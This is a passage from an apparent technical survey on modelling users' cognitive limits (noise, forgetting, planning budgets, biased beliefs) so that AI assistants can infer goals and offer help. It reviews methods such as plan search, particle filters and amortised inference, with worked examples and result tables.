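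A user with faulty memory acts sensibly on what they still remember. If they have a 20% chance each day of forgetting where they saved a file, they have a 33% chance of still remembering after five days. Their mistakes depend on how much time has passed, and can be serious as well as trivial. An assistant that assumed perfect memory might mistake a repeated search for renewed interest. *More Than Irrational* includes a memory-decay model of this kind.

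### One scheme for all of them

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) defines a planner broadly enough to include every form above. The planner takes a setting and a list of parameters, and returns behaviour. It has a recognition rule, which turns what the user observes into an internal state such as a belief, and a decision rule, which turns that state into an action. False beliefs and forgetting go into the recognition rule, while noise, habits and planning budgets go into the decision rule. The designer chooses which parameters to fix and which to infer. For example, a designer who already knows the reward can fix it and infer only the limits.

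Jarrett and colleagues work out one version in detail. Write $z$ for the internal state and $m$ for a possible account of how the world works. The user chooses actions, and weighs these accounts, by

$$\pi(a \mid z) \propto p_0(a)\,e^{f\,Q(z,a)}, \qquad q(m \mid z,a) \propto q_0(m)\,e^{g\,K(z,a,m)}.$$

The left-hand rule is the information-cost rule, with *flexibility* $f$ in place of $\beta$. The right-hand rule applies the same formula to beliefs. It starts from an unbiased belief $q_0$ and shifts it towards accounts in which things turn out well, as measured by their value $K$. The user's *optimism* $g$ controls the size of the shift. For example, suppose a traveller's unbiased belief gives a train even odds of being on time, and "on time" is worth 10 while "late" is worth 8. With $g = 0.5$, the traveller believes the train will be on time with probability 0.73. A third parameter, *adaptivity*,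 is how readily beliefs change in response to surprising evidence.

Familiar kinds of user correspond to particular parameter settings. Unlimited flexibility with $g = 0$ gives the optimal planner. With limited flexibility, a uniform default gives the softmax user who allows for future mistakes, and any other default gives a user with habits. A negative $g$ gives a user who plans for the worst. This version has no parameter for planning depth or forgetting, so a designer who needs them has to add them to the general definition.

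A simulation of doctors diagnosing patients shows why it helps to separate the parameters. Half the patients have a disease, and each test is right 70% of the time. Each test lowers the doctor's reward by 1, a correct diagnosis raises it by 10, and a wrong one lowers it by 36. A doctor without biases waits for three positive tests in a row, which put the probability of disease at 0.93. Two biased doctors stop after two, when the probability is 0.84, but for different reasons. One overestimates what the tests prove, while the other reads them correctly but settles for less evidence.

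Ordinary reward learning can't distinguish these doctors. It estimates that the first doctor weighs a wrong diagnosis 2.7 times as heavily as a correct one, and the second 2.6 times, when the true figure is 3.6 for both. Both therefore appear to care too little about mistakes. The fuller model recovers the difference between them, which shows what kind of help each doctor needs.

Jarrett and colleagues also applied the model to records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease. The estimated optimism of the clinicians who ordered brain scans was 0.26 over all patients but 0.0004 for patients older than 75. Nobody knows the clinicians' true optimism, and the researchers chose the costs and benefits, so an error in those figures could look like a bias in the clinicians. They describe their parameters as an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour, not a claim about what happens in a clinician's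 head.

All these forms represent what the user wants as a reward function, and attribute everything else to limits. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* considers this too narrow, and argues that models should also cover the reasons people act on. Within that restriction, the main forms compare as follows:

| Form | Main parameters | Typical error | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Softmax parameter $\beta$ | Random slips, mostly between options of similar value | Consistent mistakes, and the difficulty of the problem |
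| Information cost | Default $p_0$ and effort $\beta$ | Keeping a habit when a change would be better | How long a good option takes to find |
| Distorted problem | The distortion, such as demand bias $\theta$, a 500-metre limit, discounting $k$ or a false belief | The same mistake in the same direction, even when the stakes are high | Where the distortion comes from, and whether an explanation would remove it |
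| Limited computation | Planning budget | Success on easy problems and failure on hard ones | Mistakes on problems well within the budget |
| Faulty memory | Rate of forgetting | Repeated searches and outdated choices after a delay | Mistakes made with all the information in view |

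## How can an assistant infer goals and limits from what a user does?

With any of these forms, a designer can predict what a user with a given goal and limits will do. An assistant has to do the reverse and infer the goal and limits from what the user did. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer, but computing it usually takes far longer than a user will wait. Researchers have found several ways to speed up the computation, most of which rely on a strong assumption about how the user thinks.

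### The exact calculation and its cost

Write $R$ for the user's goal, $\theta$ for their limits, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ for the situation and the user's action at step $t$. After $T$ steps, the assistant's belief about both unknowns is

$$p(R, \theta \mid s_{1:T}, a_{1:T}) \;\propto\; p(R,\theta)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t \mid s_t; R, \theta).$$

This extends the joint assistant's calculation from the café example to any number of steps, with $p(R,\theta)$ as the starting belief, or *prior*. To infer what the user wants, the assistant takes each goal and adds up the probabilities of all the candidates with that goal, whatever their limits.

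Evaluating the user model, $\pi$, takes the most computation. To know how likely a candidate user was to take an action, the assistant has to reproduce that user's planning. Çelikok and colleagues note that if users plan $T$ steps ahead, the assistant must solve a $T$-step planning problem every time it evaluates this probability. Someone who chooses between three roads at every corner and looks ten corners ahead has $3^{10}$ = 59,049 routes to compare. With 20 possible destinations, the assistant has more than a million routes to consider, and it may have to start again at the next corner. Good planning algorithms skip most of these routes, but every added candidate still increases the computation. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, training a separate policy for each planning depth took 4.0 to 4.4 times as much processor time as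 the standard method.

Limits can also make the calculation faster, because a user who considers few options is quick to simulate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed in 2024 that the computation needed for exact inference about such users grows with the number of possible goals times the user's planning budget times the number of actions. With 20 goals, a budget of 38 search steps and 30 actions, a computer needs 22,800 search steps, which it can do very quickly.

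### Users who plan a little, act and replan

An earlier system from the same group relied on this saving. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a user who searches for a plan until a budget runs out, carries out the partial plan, and searches again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens.

The budget is the number of situations the user examines in one bout of planning, and it varies randomly between bouts. In the main experiments, the user had a 95% chance of wanting to continue after each situation and ended the search the second time they did not. This gives an average budget of 2 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 38 situations.

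The user tends to examine more promising situations first. Let $f$ be the estimated length of a plan that passes through a situation, counting the steps needed to get there plus a guess at the steps remaining. The user examines that situation next with probability proportional to $e^{-f/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the noise in the search. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and two situations with estimates of 10 and 10.2 steps, the user picks the one with the shorter estimate 88% of the time. When the budget runs out, the user heads for the last situation they selected.

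In this model, all the user's mistakes come from planning, so one bad plan can lead to several wrong steps in a row.

The method for inferring goals is called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. It keeps a collection of hypotheses, or *particles*, each of which consists of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it:

1. Draw the goals from the prior. In the main experiments there were ten hypotheses for each possible goal.
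2. When the user acts, check whether each hypothesis already has a plan for this step. If it does, keep the plan. If it doesn't, run the limited search to extend it.
3. Raise or lower the weight of each hypothesis according to how well its prediction matches what happened.
4. If a few hypotheses have gained most of the weight, copy those and drop the weak ones.
5. Optionally, "rejuvenate" the collection by trying goals close to the user's current position, or by replanning from the point where a hypothesis went wrong.

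Step 2 saves most of the computation because only a few plans need extending at a time. Step 3 penalizes mismatches heavily but allows for some error in the observations. On a grid, a hypothesis that places the user one square from their true position keeps only about 1/3,000 of the weight it would have with a perfect match.

The method was compared with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes a complete softmax policy for every possible goal before it observes any actions. Some of the puzzles were too large for that, so the comparison included a second version that was given the test routes in advance, which no real assistant would have, and could focus its computation on the relevant situations. The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the actions, and the average computing time per action.

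| Puzzle | Possible goals | Plan search | Softmax | Softmax with advance information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

In the gem and server puzzles, the ordinary softmax method did no better than guessing because it could not finish its planning, so these results are weak evidence about whether softmax describes users badly. With advance information, the softmax method ranked the true goal first more often than plan search did in every puzzle, but plan search reached high confidence sooner. Halfway through the block puzzle, plan search gave the true goal a probability of 0.83, compared with 0.29 for softmax with advance information.

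A third approach computes the best route to every goal at every step and favours goals for which the user has taken few detours. It was usually the most accurate, but in the server puzzle it took about 330 seconds per action for imperfect users. Plan search took 27 seconds, which would still be too slow for most interfaces.

Plan search has its clearest advantage when users' plans go wrong, which is also when an assistant is most useful. In one example, a player wants a blue gem behind two locked doors and holds a single key. Two more keys lie nearby, but the player ignores them, opens the first door and gets stuck. Plan search identified the blue gem as the goal when the player turned towards the door, and its answer stayed the same afterwards. The softmax method rated a red gem that was quicker to reach as more likely, and its estimate stopped changing once no gem was reachable. The best-route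 method assumes that every goal can still be reached, so it returned to equal odds for all three gems.

However, the evidence for it is a handful of illustrative routes. Those examples also needed the rejuvenation step, which adds computing time and which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found hard to tune. They switched this step off for the experiments in the table, so the method that coped with failed plans was slower than the table's times suggest.

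The researchers also tested the method on five people, who each played 30 puzzles. It ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem puzzles and 73% of the time in the block puzzles, which is encouraging for a user model not fitted to these players. But it used the same budget and search noise settings for everyone, so although it allows for limits when it infers a goal, it doesn't learn how limited a particular person is.

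Hämäläinen, Çelikok and Kaski also object in *Differentiable User Models* (2022) that the user in this model starts planning from scratch when the interaction begins. Real users may already have a plan when they arrive, which an assistant could mistake for unusually deep thinking.

Later versions have tried to handle more goals. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) adds what the user says as evidence, but its method goes through every possible goal, plan and command, which becomes infeasible when there are too many. In another 2024 paper, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the current situation to generate possible goals. For example, if an "i" already sits on an "n" in a block puzzle, the program proposes the word "pink" and then checks it against the player's moves.

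### Learning how long a user thinks

Jacob and colleagues treat the planning budget as something to learn. They assume that a user runs a step-by-step planning procedure and stops after $b$ steps. The budget can change from one decision to the next, so each user or group $i$ has a distribution $p(b \mid \eta_i)$ that describes how often they spend each amount. The method looks for the goal $R$ and the distributions that best explain the observed actions:

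$$\max_{R,\,\eta}\; \sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} \log \sum_b p(b \mid \eta_i)\,\pi(a \mid s; R, b).$$

The outer sums cover every user and every action, and the inner sum covers every budget the user might have spent on that action. The result is a single best estimate of the goal, instead of a probability for every goal.

The inner sum needs the user's choice at every possible budget. The researchers compute these choices in a single run by using *anytime algorithms*, which can stop at any moment and return the best answer so far. A 20-step run also produces the answers for budgets 1 to 19 along the way, so recording all 20 answers takes 20 steps. Computing each one separately would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps.

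The first test used simulated users in mazes with five exits, each worth a different amount. The users looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead and used a rule of thumb to judge the squares they reached. The method inferred all five numbers of moves almost perfectly. It predicted 44% of moves in situations it had not been trained on, compared with 20% for a softmax model and 16% for a model that assumed everyone looks 20 moves ahead.

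This test favoured the method, because the simulated users planned in the way it assumed. The softmax comparison is also odd, because guessing at random among four directions would be right 25% of the time. The estimated budgets were almost exactly right, so the researchers attribute the remaining prediction errors to wrong estimates of what the exits were worth. The method was therefore better at learning these users' limits than their goals.

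The other two tests used data from people. In a colour-naming game, a speaker sees three patches and describes one of them so that a listener can pick it out. "Purple" doesn't single out a patch if two are purple, so a speaker who thinks about the listener may call the bluer one "blue". A listener can reason about why the speaker chose "blue", the speaker can anticipate this, and so on. The budget is the number of iterations of this reasoning. The data covered 46,994 rounds in 948 games.

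The inferred budgets made sense. Speakers seemed to reason about the listener only in the hardest rounds, where the colours were most alike. The least successful pairs of players always spoke literally, while the more successful ones sometimes thought about the listener. But the budgets hardly improved the predictions:

| Model | Grouping players by skill | Grouping rounds by difficulty |
|---|---|---|
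| Inferred budget | 84.0% | 82.7% |
| Inferred softmax parameter | 83.9% | 83.5% |

These figures are the share of rounds in which the model identified the speaker's target. A model with no reasoning about the other player reached 83.3%. Since all the models are given the three colours, the literal meaning of the words is usually enough to identify the target.

For chess, the researchers used a neural network trained on about 6 million moves from an online chess site to judge positions and suggest likely moves. They combined it with a search procedure that explores one more position at each step, then inferred the number of steps from about 50,000 moves by players of known strength. The inferred number was higher for stronger players, against stronger opponents, and in games with more time per move. Van Opheusden and colleagues found a similar effect of time in four-in-a-row, though the effect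 in chess could also partly reflect who chooses to play slower games.

Predictions again improved only slightly. With players grouped by strength, the method predicted 44.17% of moves correctly, compared with 42.06% for the network alone. The best existing method predicted 43.77%, or about 48 fewer of the 12,040 moves. It also searches, but it adjusts how strongly the player sticks to familiar moves instead of how long they think. So chess provides no direct evidence that the method is better than softmax, though it does show that search helps to explain human moves.

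According to MIT EECS's *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior*, Jacob was most struck that the budget is "very interpretable". That seems to be the method's main advantage, because an assistant can do more with an estimate of how far someone looks ahead than with a general noise level. The method can also infer a person's constraints from just a few traces of behaviour, according to the article. The tests with people support a weaker claim, because they estimated budgets for whole groups of players. In chess, the goal was also known, since everyone was trying to win.

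### Users who forget

A user with a poor memory is harder to model, because the assistant has to infer what the user currently remembers as well as how fast they forget. *More Than Irrational* solves this problem for a simulated user in a T-shaped maze. The user starts in a hallway. A room at the bottom of the hallway contains an object, such as a ball, and the top splits into two arms. The user earns a reward for choosing the arm that matches the object, but the reward shrinks with every step, and the user can see only the squares next to them.

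At each step, every stored sighting of the object has a probability $\theta$ of disappearing from memory. The user then works out where the reward probably is from what they still remember, and chooses well given that belief. The model produces different behaviour at different rates of forgetting:

- With $\theta = 0$, the user takes one look at the object and goes straight to the right arm.
- With $\theta = 0.4$, they stay to look several times. A single sighting survives four steps only 13% of the time, but at least one of three equally old sightings does so 34% of the time.
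- With $\theta = 0.7$, they often forget on the way and return to check.
- With $\theta = 1$, they don't look at the object at all, and guess.

The last user wants the reward as much as the others do, but gains nothing from looking at something they will immediately forget. An observer might wrongly conclude that this user doesn't care which arm is right.

Let $m_t$ be the contents of the user's memory at step $t$, $o_t$ what the user has just seen, and $h_t$ everything the assistant has observed so far, including the user's latest action $a_t$. The assistant's belief about the memory and the rate of forgetting is then

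$$p(m_t, \theta \mid h_t) \;\propto\; \pi(a_t \mid m_t; \theta) \sum_{m_{t-1}} p(m_t \mid m_{t-1}, o_t, \theta)\; p(m_{t-1}, \theta \mid h_{t-1}).$$

Read from right to left, the formula starts with the previous belief, accounts for memory decay and the new observation, and then measures how well the result explains the user's action. The sum covers every possible state of the user's memory, and the number of states grows quickly. According to the paper, exact inference after $t$ steps requires computation proportional to $|\mathcal{S}|^t\, t!$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of situations in the maze. The factor $t!$ alone is about 3.6 million after ten steps.

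The *nested particle filter* replaces this sum with a sample. It keeps a list of candidate rates of forgetting and, for each rate, a collection of guesses about what the user remembers. After each action, it does the following:

1. It lets every guessed memory decay at its candidate rate and adds the latest observation.
2. It works out what a user with that memory would believe.
3. It looks up how likely such a user was to take the observed action, and multiplies the weight of the guess by this probability.
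4. It multiplies the weight of each candidate rate by the average of these probabilities over its guesses.

Suppose the assistant considers only two forgetting rates per step, 0.1 and 0.7, equally likely at first. The user saw the ball two steps ago and now turns back towards the room. Assume a user who remembers the ball turns back 5% of the time, and one who has forgotten it does so 90% of the time. At a rate of 0.1, the user still remembers with probability 0.81, so the overall chance of turning back is 0.81 × 0.05 + 0.19 × 0.9 = 0.21. At a rate of 0.7, it is 0.82. Seeing the user turn back therefore raises the probability of the higher rate from 0.50 to 0.80. The probability that the user has forgotten the ball is now 0.96, so the assistant can act on that immediately, even though it is still unsure of the user's forgetting rate.

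Step 3 is fast because the researchers had already solved the user's planning problem. They used reinforcement learning to train one policy for each of eleven rates, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so the assistant doesn't have to do this slow calculation while the user waits. This works for a single limit, but adding a second limit with eleven values would require 121 policies.

In the tests, the filter tracked simulated users for 100 steps. Its average error in estimating the rate of forgetting was 90% lower by step 45 than after the first step, and 95% lower by step 78. The final error was 0.0087, much smaller than the gap of 0.1 between neighbouring candidate rates. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the filter took a while to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because users with those rates often act alike. The estimates also converged more slowly at one extreme setting of the users' decision noise.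 The main text and the appendix define this setting in opposite ways, so it is unclear whether these users were very random or very consistent.

These results are excellent, but they come from an ideal case. Every simulated user forgot exactly as the filter assumed, at one of the eleven rates on the filter's list. The assistant also knew the maze and the reward, so it inferred only the user's memory limit and beliefs. The researchers acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users.

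They then gave these estimates to a simulated assistant that knew where the reward was. At each step it could do nothing, incur a small penalty to remind the user of something they had seen, or incur a larger one to recommend a move. It used reinforcement learning to work out when each kind of help was worthwhile. It rarely interrupted users with forgetting rates up to 0.3. Between 0.4 and 0.8 it gave many more reminders and some recommendations, usually just before the user had to choose an arm. At 0.9 and above it relied more on recommendations, because these users would forget a reminder almost immediately.

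This pattern is sensible, but it depends on how the simulated users respond to help. They always believe a reminder, and they follow a recommendation whenever they are unsure enough. The assistant would need a different user model for a real user who found the reminders annoying.

### Two reasons to reject a suggestion

The same researchers have since dropped the assumption that the goal is known. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, consider an assistant that suggests changes to a piece of work, such as a program or a design, which the user accepts or rejects. A rejection can mean that the user dislikes the change, or that the change is too large to check. The probability of acceptance is

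$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\Delta V$ is how much the user would gain from the change, $d$ is the size of the change, and $g$ is an increasing function such as $g(d) = d^2$. The user's limit is $\rho$, which measures how quickly changes become harder to evaluate as they get larger, and $\kappa$ measures how decisively the user responds. This is the information-cost rule from the previous section applied to two options, with a default that favours rejection more strongly as the change gets larger.

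This example uses invented numbers to show how a user's two answers separate a preference from a limit. An assistant suggests rewriting a whole document in a new style ($d = 3$), and the user rejects it. The assistant then suggests rewriting one paragraph in the same style ($d = 1$), and the user accepts. The full rewrite is worth 4 to a user who wants the new style and −1 to one who doesn't. The paragraph rewrite is worth 1.5 and −0.5 to them, respectively. Let $\kappa = 2$, with $\rho = 0.1$ for users who check changes easily and $\rho = 1$ for those who struggle to.

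| Kind of user | Rejects the full rewrite | Accepts the paragraph | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the style, checks easily | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Wants the style, struggles to check | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Doesn't want it, checks easily | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Doesn't want it, struggles to check | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The assistant ends up fairly confident that the user wants the new style but can't evaluate large changes. An assistant that assumed everyone can easily evaluate changes would still think there was less than a 1% chance that the user wants the style, because the first rejection would have almost ruled that out.

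In their simulations, Zhu and colleagues calculate these probabilities exactly for every combination of preference, limit and decisiveness on a short list. They note that this method does not scale to open-ended design tasks, where nobody can list all the preferences a user might have. The size of a change is only a rough guide to how hard it is to check. In a program, a one-line edit that many other parts depend on may be harder to check than a long edit that affects nothing else.

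### Making the most of scarce data

These simulated users provided as much data as the researchers wanted. A real assistant may see only a few informative actions before its help is needed. Çelikok and colleagues note that gathering more data can burden the user, who may have to respond to suggestions that teach the assistant something but don't help with the task.

One remedy is to start with a better prior, based on behavioural research. Suppose an assistant is estimating how often a user forgets where they saved a file. It has watched them look for a file twice, and both times they had forgotten. If it began with all rates equally likely, its estimate is now 75%. If earlier research suggested a rate of about 20%, and the designer gave this as much weight as 20 observations, the estimate is (4 + 2) / (20 + 2) = 27%. This is much more sensible for most people, but if a user forgets 80% of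 the time, the assistant would need about 20 observations before its estimate reached even 50%. A strong prior therefore works worst for unusual users, who may need the most help.

The prior can also come from other users. A *hierarchical model* estimates how a limit varies across a population and treats each person's value as one draw from that distribution. The estimate for a new user starts from the population's pattern and relies more on that person's data as they accumulate. The chess study used a simpler form of pooling, in which all players in a group shared one distribution of budgets.

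Records of how people plan, forget and make mistakes are sensitive, so pooling them puts users' privacy at risk. Çelikok and colleagues warn that removing names and other identifiers is not enough protection, and they call for better ways to share such data. Hämäläinen and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which adds carefully chosen noise so that the result barely depends on any one person's records. The noise also makes the estimates less precise, particularly for small groups of similar users.

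A designer can also choose tasks in which each action reveals more about the user. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) selects environments by how much a person's behaviour in them should reduce uncertainty about their planning limits. This suits a short calibration exercise better than everyday assistance, because people rarely let an assistant choose their tasks.

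### Replacing the slow calculation

Better priors don't solve the problem of computing time. For many detailed cognitive models, the probability of an action has no usable formula. The model of menu search from cognitive science, for example, can simulate someone looking for an item, but nobody can write down how probable a given search was. *Likelihood-free inference* avoids the need for this number. Its best-known form, approximate Bayesian computation, works by trial and error:

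1. Draw candidate values for the user's limits from the prior.
2. Simulate a user with those values doing the same task.
3. Compare the simulated behaviour with the real behaviour, using a few summary figures.
4. Keep the candidates whose figures are close, and treat them as a sample from the belief.

Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, applied this to menu search. They used only the times of people's clicks to estimate hidden quantities such as how long the eyes rest on an item and how likely the user is to recall the menu's layout. The method improved on earlier estimates and could fit individual users.

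A slow reader who remembers the menu and a fast reader who doesn't may have the same average search time, so a program that compares only averages could not tell them apart. It would also need to compare how much each user speeds up with practice. Çelikok and colleagues describe the choice of such summary figures for user models as an open problem.

Likelihood-free inference is also very slow when each simulated user has to learn how to search. Hämäläinen and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison that gave each method 700 hours of processor time for a single inference on a menu-search model, and even then probably none of the methods had converged.

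The alternative, known as *amortised* inference, is to do the slow computation once, before any user arrives. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) describes the usual procedure. A program draws many sets of parameters from the prior, simulates behaviour for each, and trains two neural networks together. One learns to summarise the behaviour, so nobody has to choose summary statistics by hand, and the other learns to estimate a probability distribution over the parameters from that summary. After training, the networks can process a new person's data almost instantly.

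A designer who changes the cognitive model normally has to train new networks. *CogFormer* (2026) and its successor in *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) instead train one network for a whole family of decision-making models, so researchers can compare many versions without retraining. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) speeds up a different step by training a network to solve the decision problem that the person faces. That step made exact inference require so much computation.

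Hämäläinen and colleagues built a version fast enough for an assistant to use during an interaction. One network converts the actions seen so far into a distribution over $z$, a short list of numbers that describes the user. Another uses $z$ to predict the user's next action. For training, a program simulates about 1,000 users, hides part of each one's behaviour, and adjusts both networks until they predict the hidden part well. The program never has to calculate the exact belief, which would be slow.

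They first tested this on simulated users in a 10-by-10 grid who differed in both their goals and how they searched for a route. In one example, after observing two routes, the system predicted the user's goal to within two squares. They then built an assistant for a two-level menu. When a simulated user had searched one sub-menu without success, the assistant suggested another.

| Assistant | Average search time | Time saved | Computing time per action |
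|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.77 s | – | – |
| Slower learning method (MAML) | 4.09 s | 14% | 1,175 ms |
| Standard transformer network | 2.92 s | 39% | 1 ms |
| The new method | 2.59 s | 46% | 8 ms |
| Told what the user wants | 2.58 s | 46% | – |

The simulated users acted about every 300 milliseconds, which was too fast for the slower method. The new method did almost as well as an assistant that already knew what the user was looking for.

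Information about the individual user improved predictions less in a related test on a single menu. The new method correctly predicted 95.3% of a user's actions after one search, compared with 92.1% for predicting what the average user would do. Most of these simulated users had settled on a few similar strategies, so there was little to learn about each one.

The researchers also tested what happens when the cognitive model is wrong. They trained the networks on simulated users whose eyes landed in a random wrong place about 35% of the time. Accuracy fell to about 86%, and rose to 93% when three quarters of the training data came from the true population. The faulty model was worth including only when data from fewer than 200 true users were available. Random errors tend to average out, so they are easier to handle than systematic biases, which Hämäläinen and colleagues say still need to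 be studied.

Their method also loses some of the information that the exact calculation provides, because none of the numbers in $z$ represents a goal, a planning depth or a rate of forgetting. These numbers help predict what the user will do, but, as in Shah and colleagues' experiment, good predictions don't guarantee that the inferred goal is correct. An assistant that relied on $z$ alone could correctly predict that a user will skip a menu item without determining whether the user doesn't want it or hasn't noticed it.

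## How should an assistant help a user whose limits it models?

An assistant that has worked out a user's goal and limits still has to decide what to do. If a chemist probably wants a more soluble molecule but only trusts small changes, the assistant could suggest a small change, argue for a large one, make a change itself, or stay quiet. Its choice also affects what it learns about the user from their reaction. Researchers first studied this problem for competent users whose goal the assistant doesn't know.

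### A competent user with an unknown goal

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) consider a user who has one goal from a known list, such as a folder to open, and takes turns with the assistant. The assistant sees every action but not the goal. It starts by assuming the user is "close to rational", which in practice means a softmax user, and adjusts this assumption as it watches them.

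If the assistant knew the goal $g$, it could calculate the long-run value $Q_g(s,a)$ of each helpful action $a$ in situation $s$. Since it doesn't, it averages over its belief:

$$H(s,a) = \sum_g P(g \mid \text{actions so far})\; Q_g(s,a).$$

Suppose opening a folder for the user saves 3 clicks if it is the right one and adds 2 if it is the wrong one. Opening it saves clicks on average only when the assistant is more than 40% sure it is the right folder, so the assistant does nothing until it is that sure.

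This rule is short-sighted because it leaves out the value of what the assistant could learn from the user's reaction. Fern and colleagues prove that the general problem of planning with such learning in mind is PSPACE-complete even when all actions have predictable results, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their proof uses unusual users, whose actions reveal nothing about their goal until it is too late to help.

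A simple rule does much better if an unwanted offer does no harm and the user accepts every offer that suits their goal. The assistant makes the offer most likely to suit the user's goal. If the user does something else, the assistant can rule out every goal that the offer would have suited and every goal that the user's own action doesn't suit. Together, these goals make up at least half of the remaining probability. With 226 equally likely goals, the assistant can therefore be wrong at most seven times.

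Twelve graduate students tried the assistant in two games. In one, they fetched objects from a grid of 49 cells while the assistant opened doors for them. Compared with an optimal player working alone, the better version of the assistant saved them 55% of the actions. An assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25%, and one that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In the other, a cooking game with eight recipes, the saving was 64%. With simulated players in the door game, planning further ahead raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but it also raised the computing time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds.

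These results depend on the user's competence. Fern and colleagues argue that people are nearly optimal at simple but tedious tasks, such as finding a folder, and that seems right. But if a user turns down a useful offer because they overlooked it or couldn't see its point, the simple rule permanently rules out their true goal. The model also leaves out the user's reasoning about the assistant, which is central to assistance games.

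### Making the limits unknown too

De Peuter and Kaski add the user's limits to what the assistant doesn't know. Write $R$ for the goal, $\theta$ for the limits, $a'$ for the assistant's advice and $a$ for what the user then does. The probability that the advice leads to situation $s'$ is

$$T_{R,\theta}(s' \mid s, a') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s, a'; R, \theta)\; T(s' \mid s, a).$$

The assistant knows the last term, which describes how the world responds to the user's action. The user model $\pi$ describes how this kind of user responds to the advice, so the same advice can have different consequences for different users. If the assistant suggests a museum 600 metres away, one user adds it to their day trip, while a user with the 500-metre limit won't consider it. This is a *hidden-parameter decision problem* because the assistant has to plan without knowing which user's version of the problem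 it faces.

The user model has two stages. First, the user picks the best action they can think of, using the softmax choice rule with parameter $\beta_1$. They then compare this action with the advice and switch with probability

$$P(a \to a') = \sigma\big(\beta_2\,[\hat Q(a') - \hat Q(a)]\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the acceptance rule of Zhu and colleagues, and $\hat Q$ is the value of an action as the user sees it, including any distortion. Comparing two options is easier than searching through all of them, so in the day-trip experiments $\beta_2$ was ten times as large as $\beta_1$.

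For example, suppose a user with $\beta_1 = 2$ and $\beta_2 = 20$ values a park at 1.0, a gallery at 1.2 and a museum at 1.5.

| Advice | Chooses the park | Chooses the gallery | Chooses the museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| "Consider the museum" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| "Consider the park" | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

Good advice almost doubles the chance of the best choice, while bad advice changes almost nothing.

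The assistant chooses its advice with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many sequences of advice and responses in simulation:

1. Draw one possible user, with a goal and a set of limits, from the current belief.
2. Pick some advice, favouring advice that has done well in earlier simulations or that few simulations have tried.
3. Let the drawn user respond, and follow the branch of the tree for what happens next.
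4. After a few steps, add up the reward according to this user's goal, and update the average for each piece of advice along the way.
5. Start again with a newly drawn user.

Drawing a new user for each simulation lets the search account for what the assistant would learn from the user's responses. Most simulated users who turn down a distant museum are users who refuse to consider distant places, so the averages in the branch after a refusal already reflect what the assistant would believe after a real one. The program doesn't have to calculate that belief separately, and the search can favour advice partly because the user's answer would be informative.

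This takes a lot of computation. In the day-trip task, the assistant ran 750,000 simulations for each suggestion, and a run of 30 interactions took about ten hours of processor time. That is about 20 minutes per suggestion, far too slow for someone planning a trip, although the researchers weren't trying to build a fast system.

### Advice against automation

An assistant that has inferred someone's goal could also do the task for them. De Peuter and Kaski compared the two approaches in simulation. One automated assistant watched the user for a while, inferred their goal and limits, and took over. Another first asked the user to compare pairs of day trips. A third acted by default but could hand a decision back when unsure.

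In 75 runs of the day-trip task, advice produced significantly better trips than all of these from the 18th interaction onwards. It started slowly because the trip was empty at first and the user had to add each place. A hybrid assistant that could give advice and edit the trip was ahead from the 8th interaction, partly because it could add a distant museum that the user would have refused to consider. When no users had this limit, editing the trip directly brought no significant advantage over advice alone.

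After two interactions, the assistant could tell with 95% accuracy whether a user had the 500-metre limit. Of two other versions, one assumed that everybody had the limit and the other that nobody did. Both fell significantly behind after 11 interactions. Before that, the assumption hardly mattered because good places remained nearby.

The inventory task shows more clearly how much each part of the assistant contributes. The simulated users managed stock for 50 steps and tended to overestimate or underestimate demand. The figures are averages over 20 runs.

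| Kind of help | Total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Acts by default, can hand decisions back | 163.1 |
| Infers the goal, then acts alone | 165.6 |
| Gives advice, assumes everyone is pessimistic | 173.3 |
| Gives advice and can also act | 175.0 |
| Gives advice, assumes nobody is biased | 175.5 |
| Gives advice, assumes everyone is optimistic | 179.9 |
| Gives advice, infers the bias | 185.5 |
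| Acts alone, knows the true goal | 187.6 |

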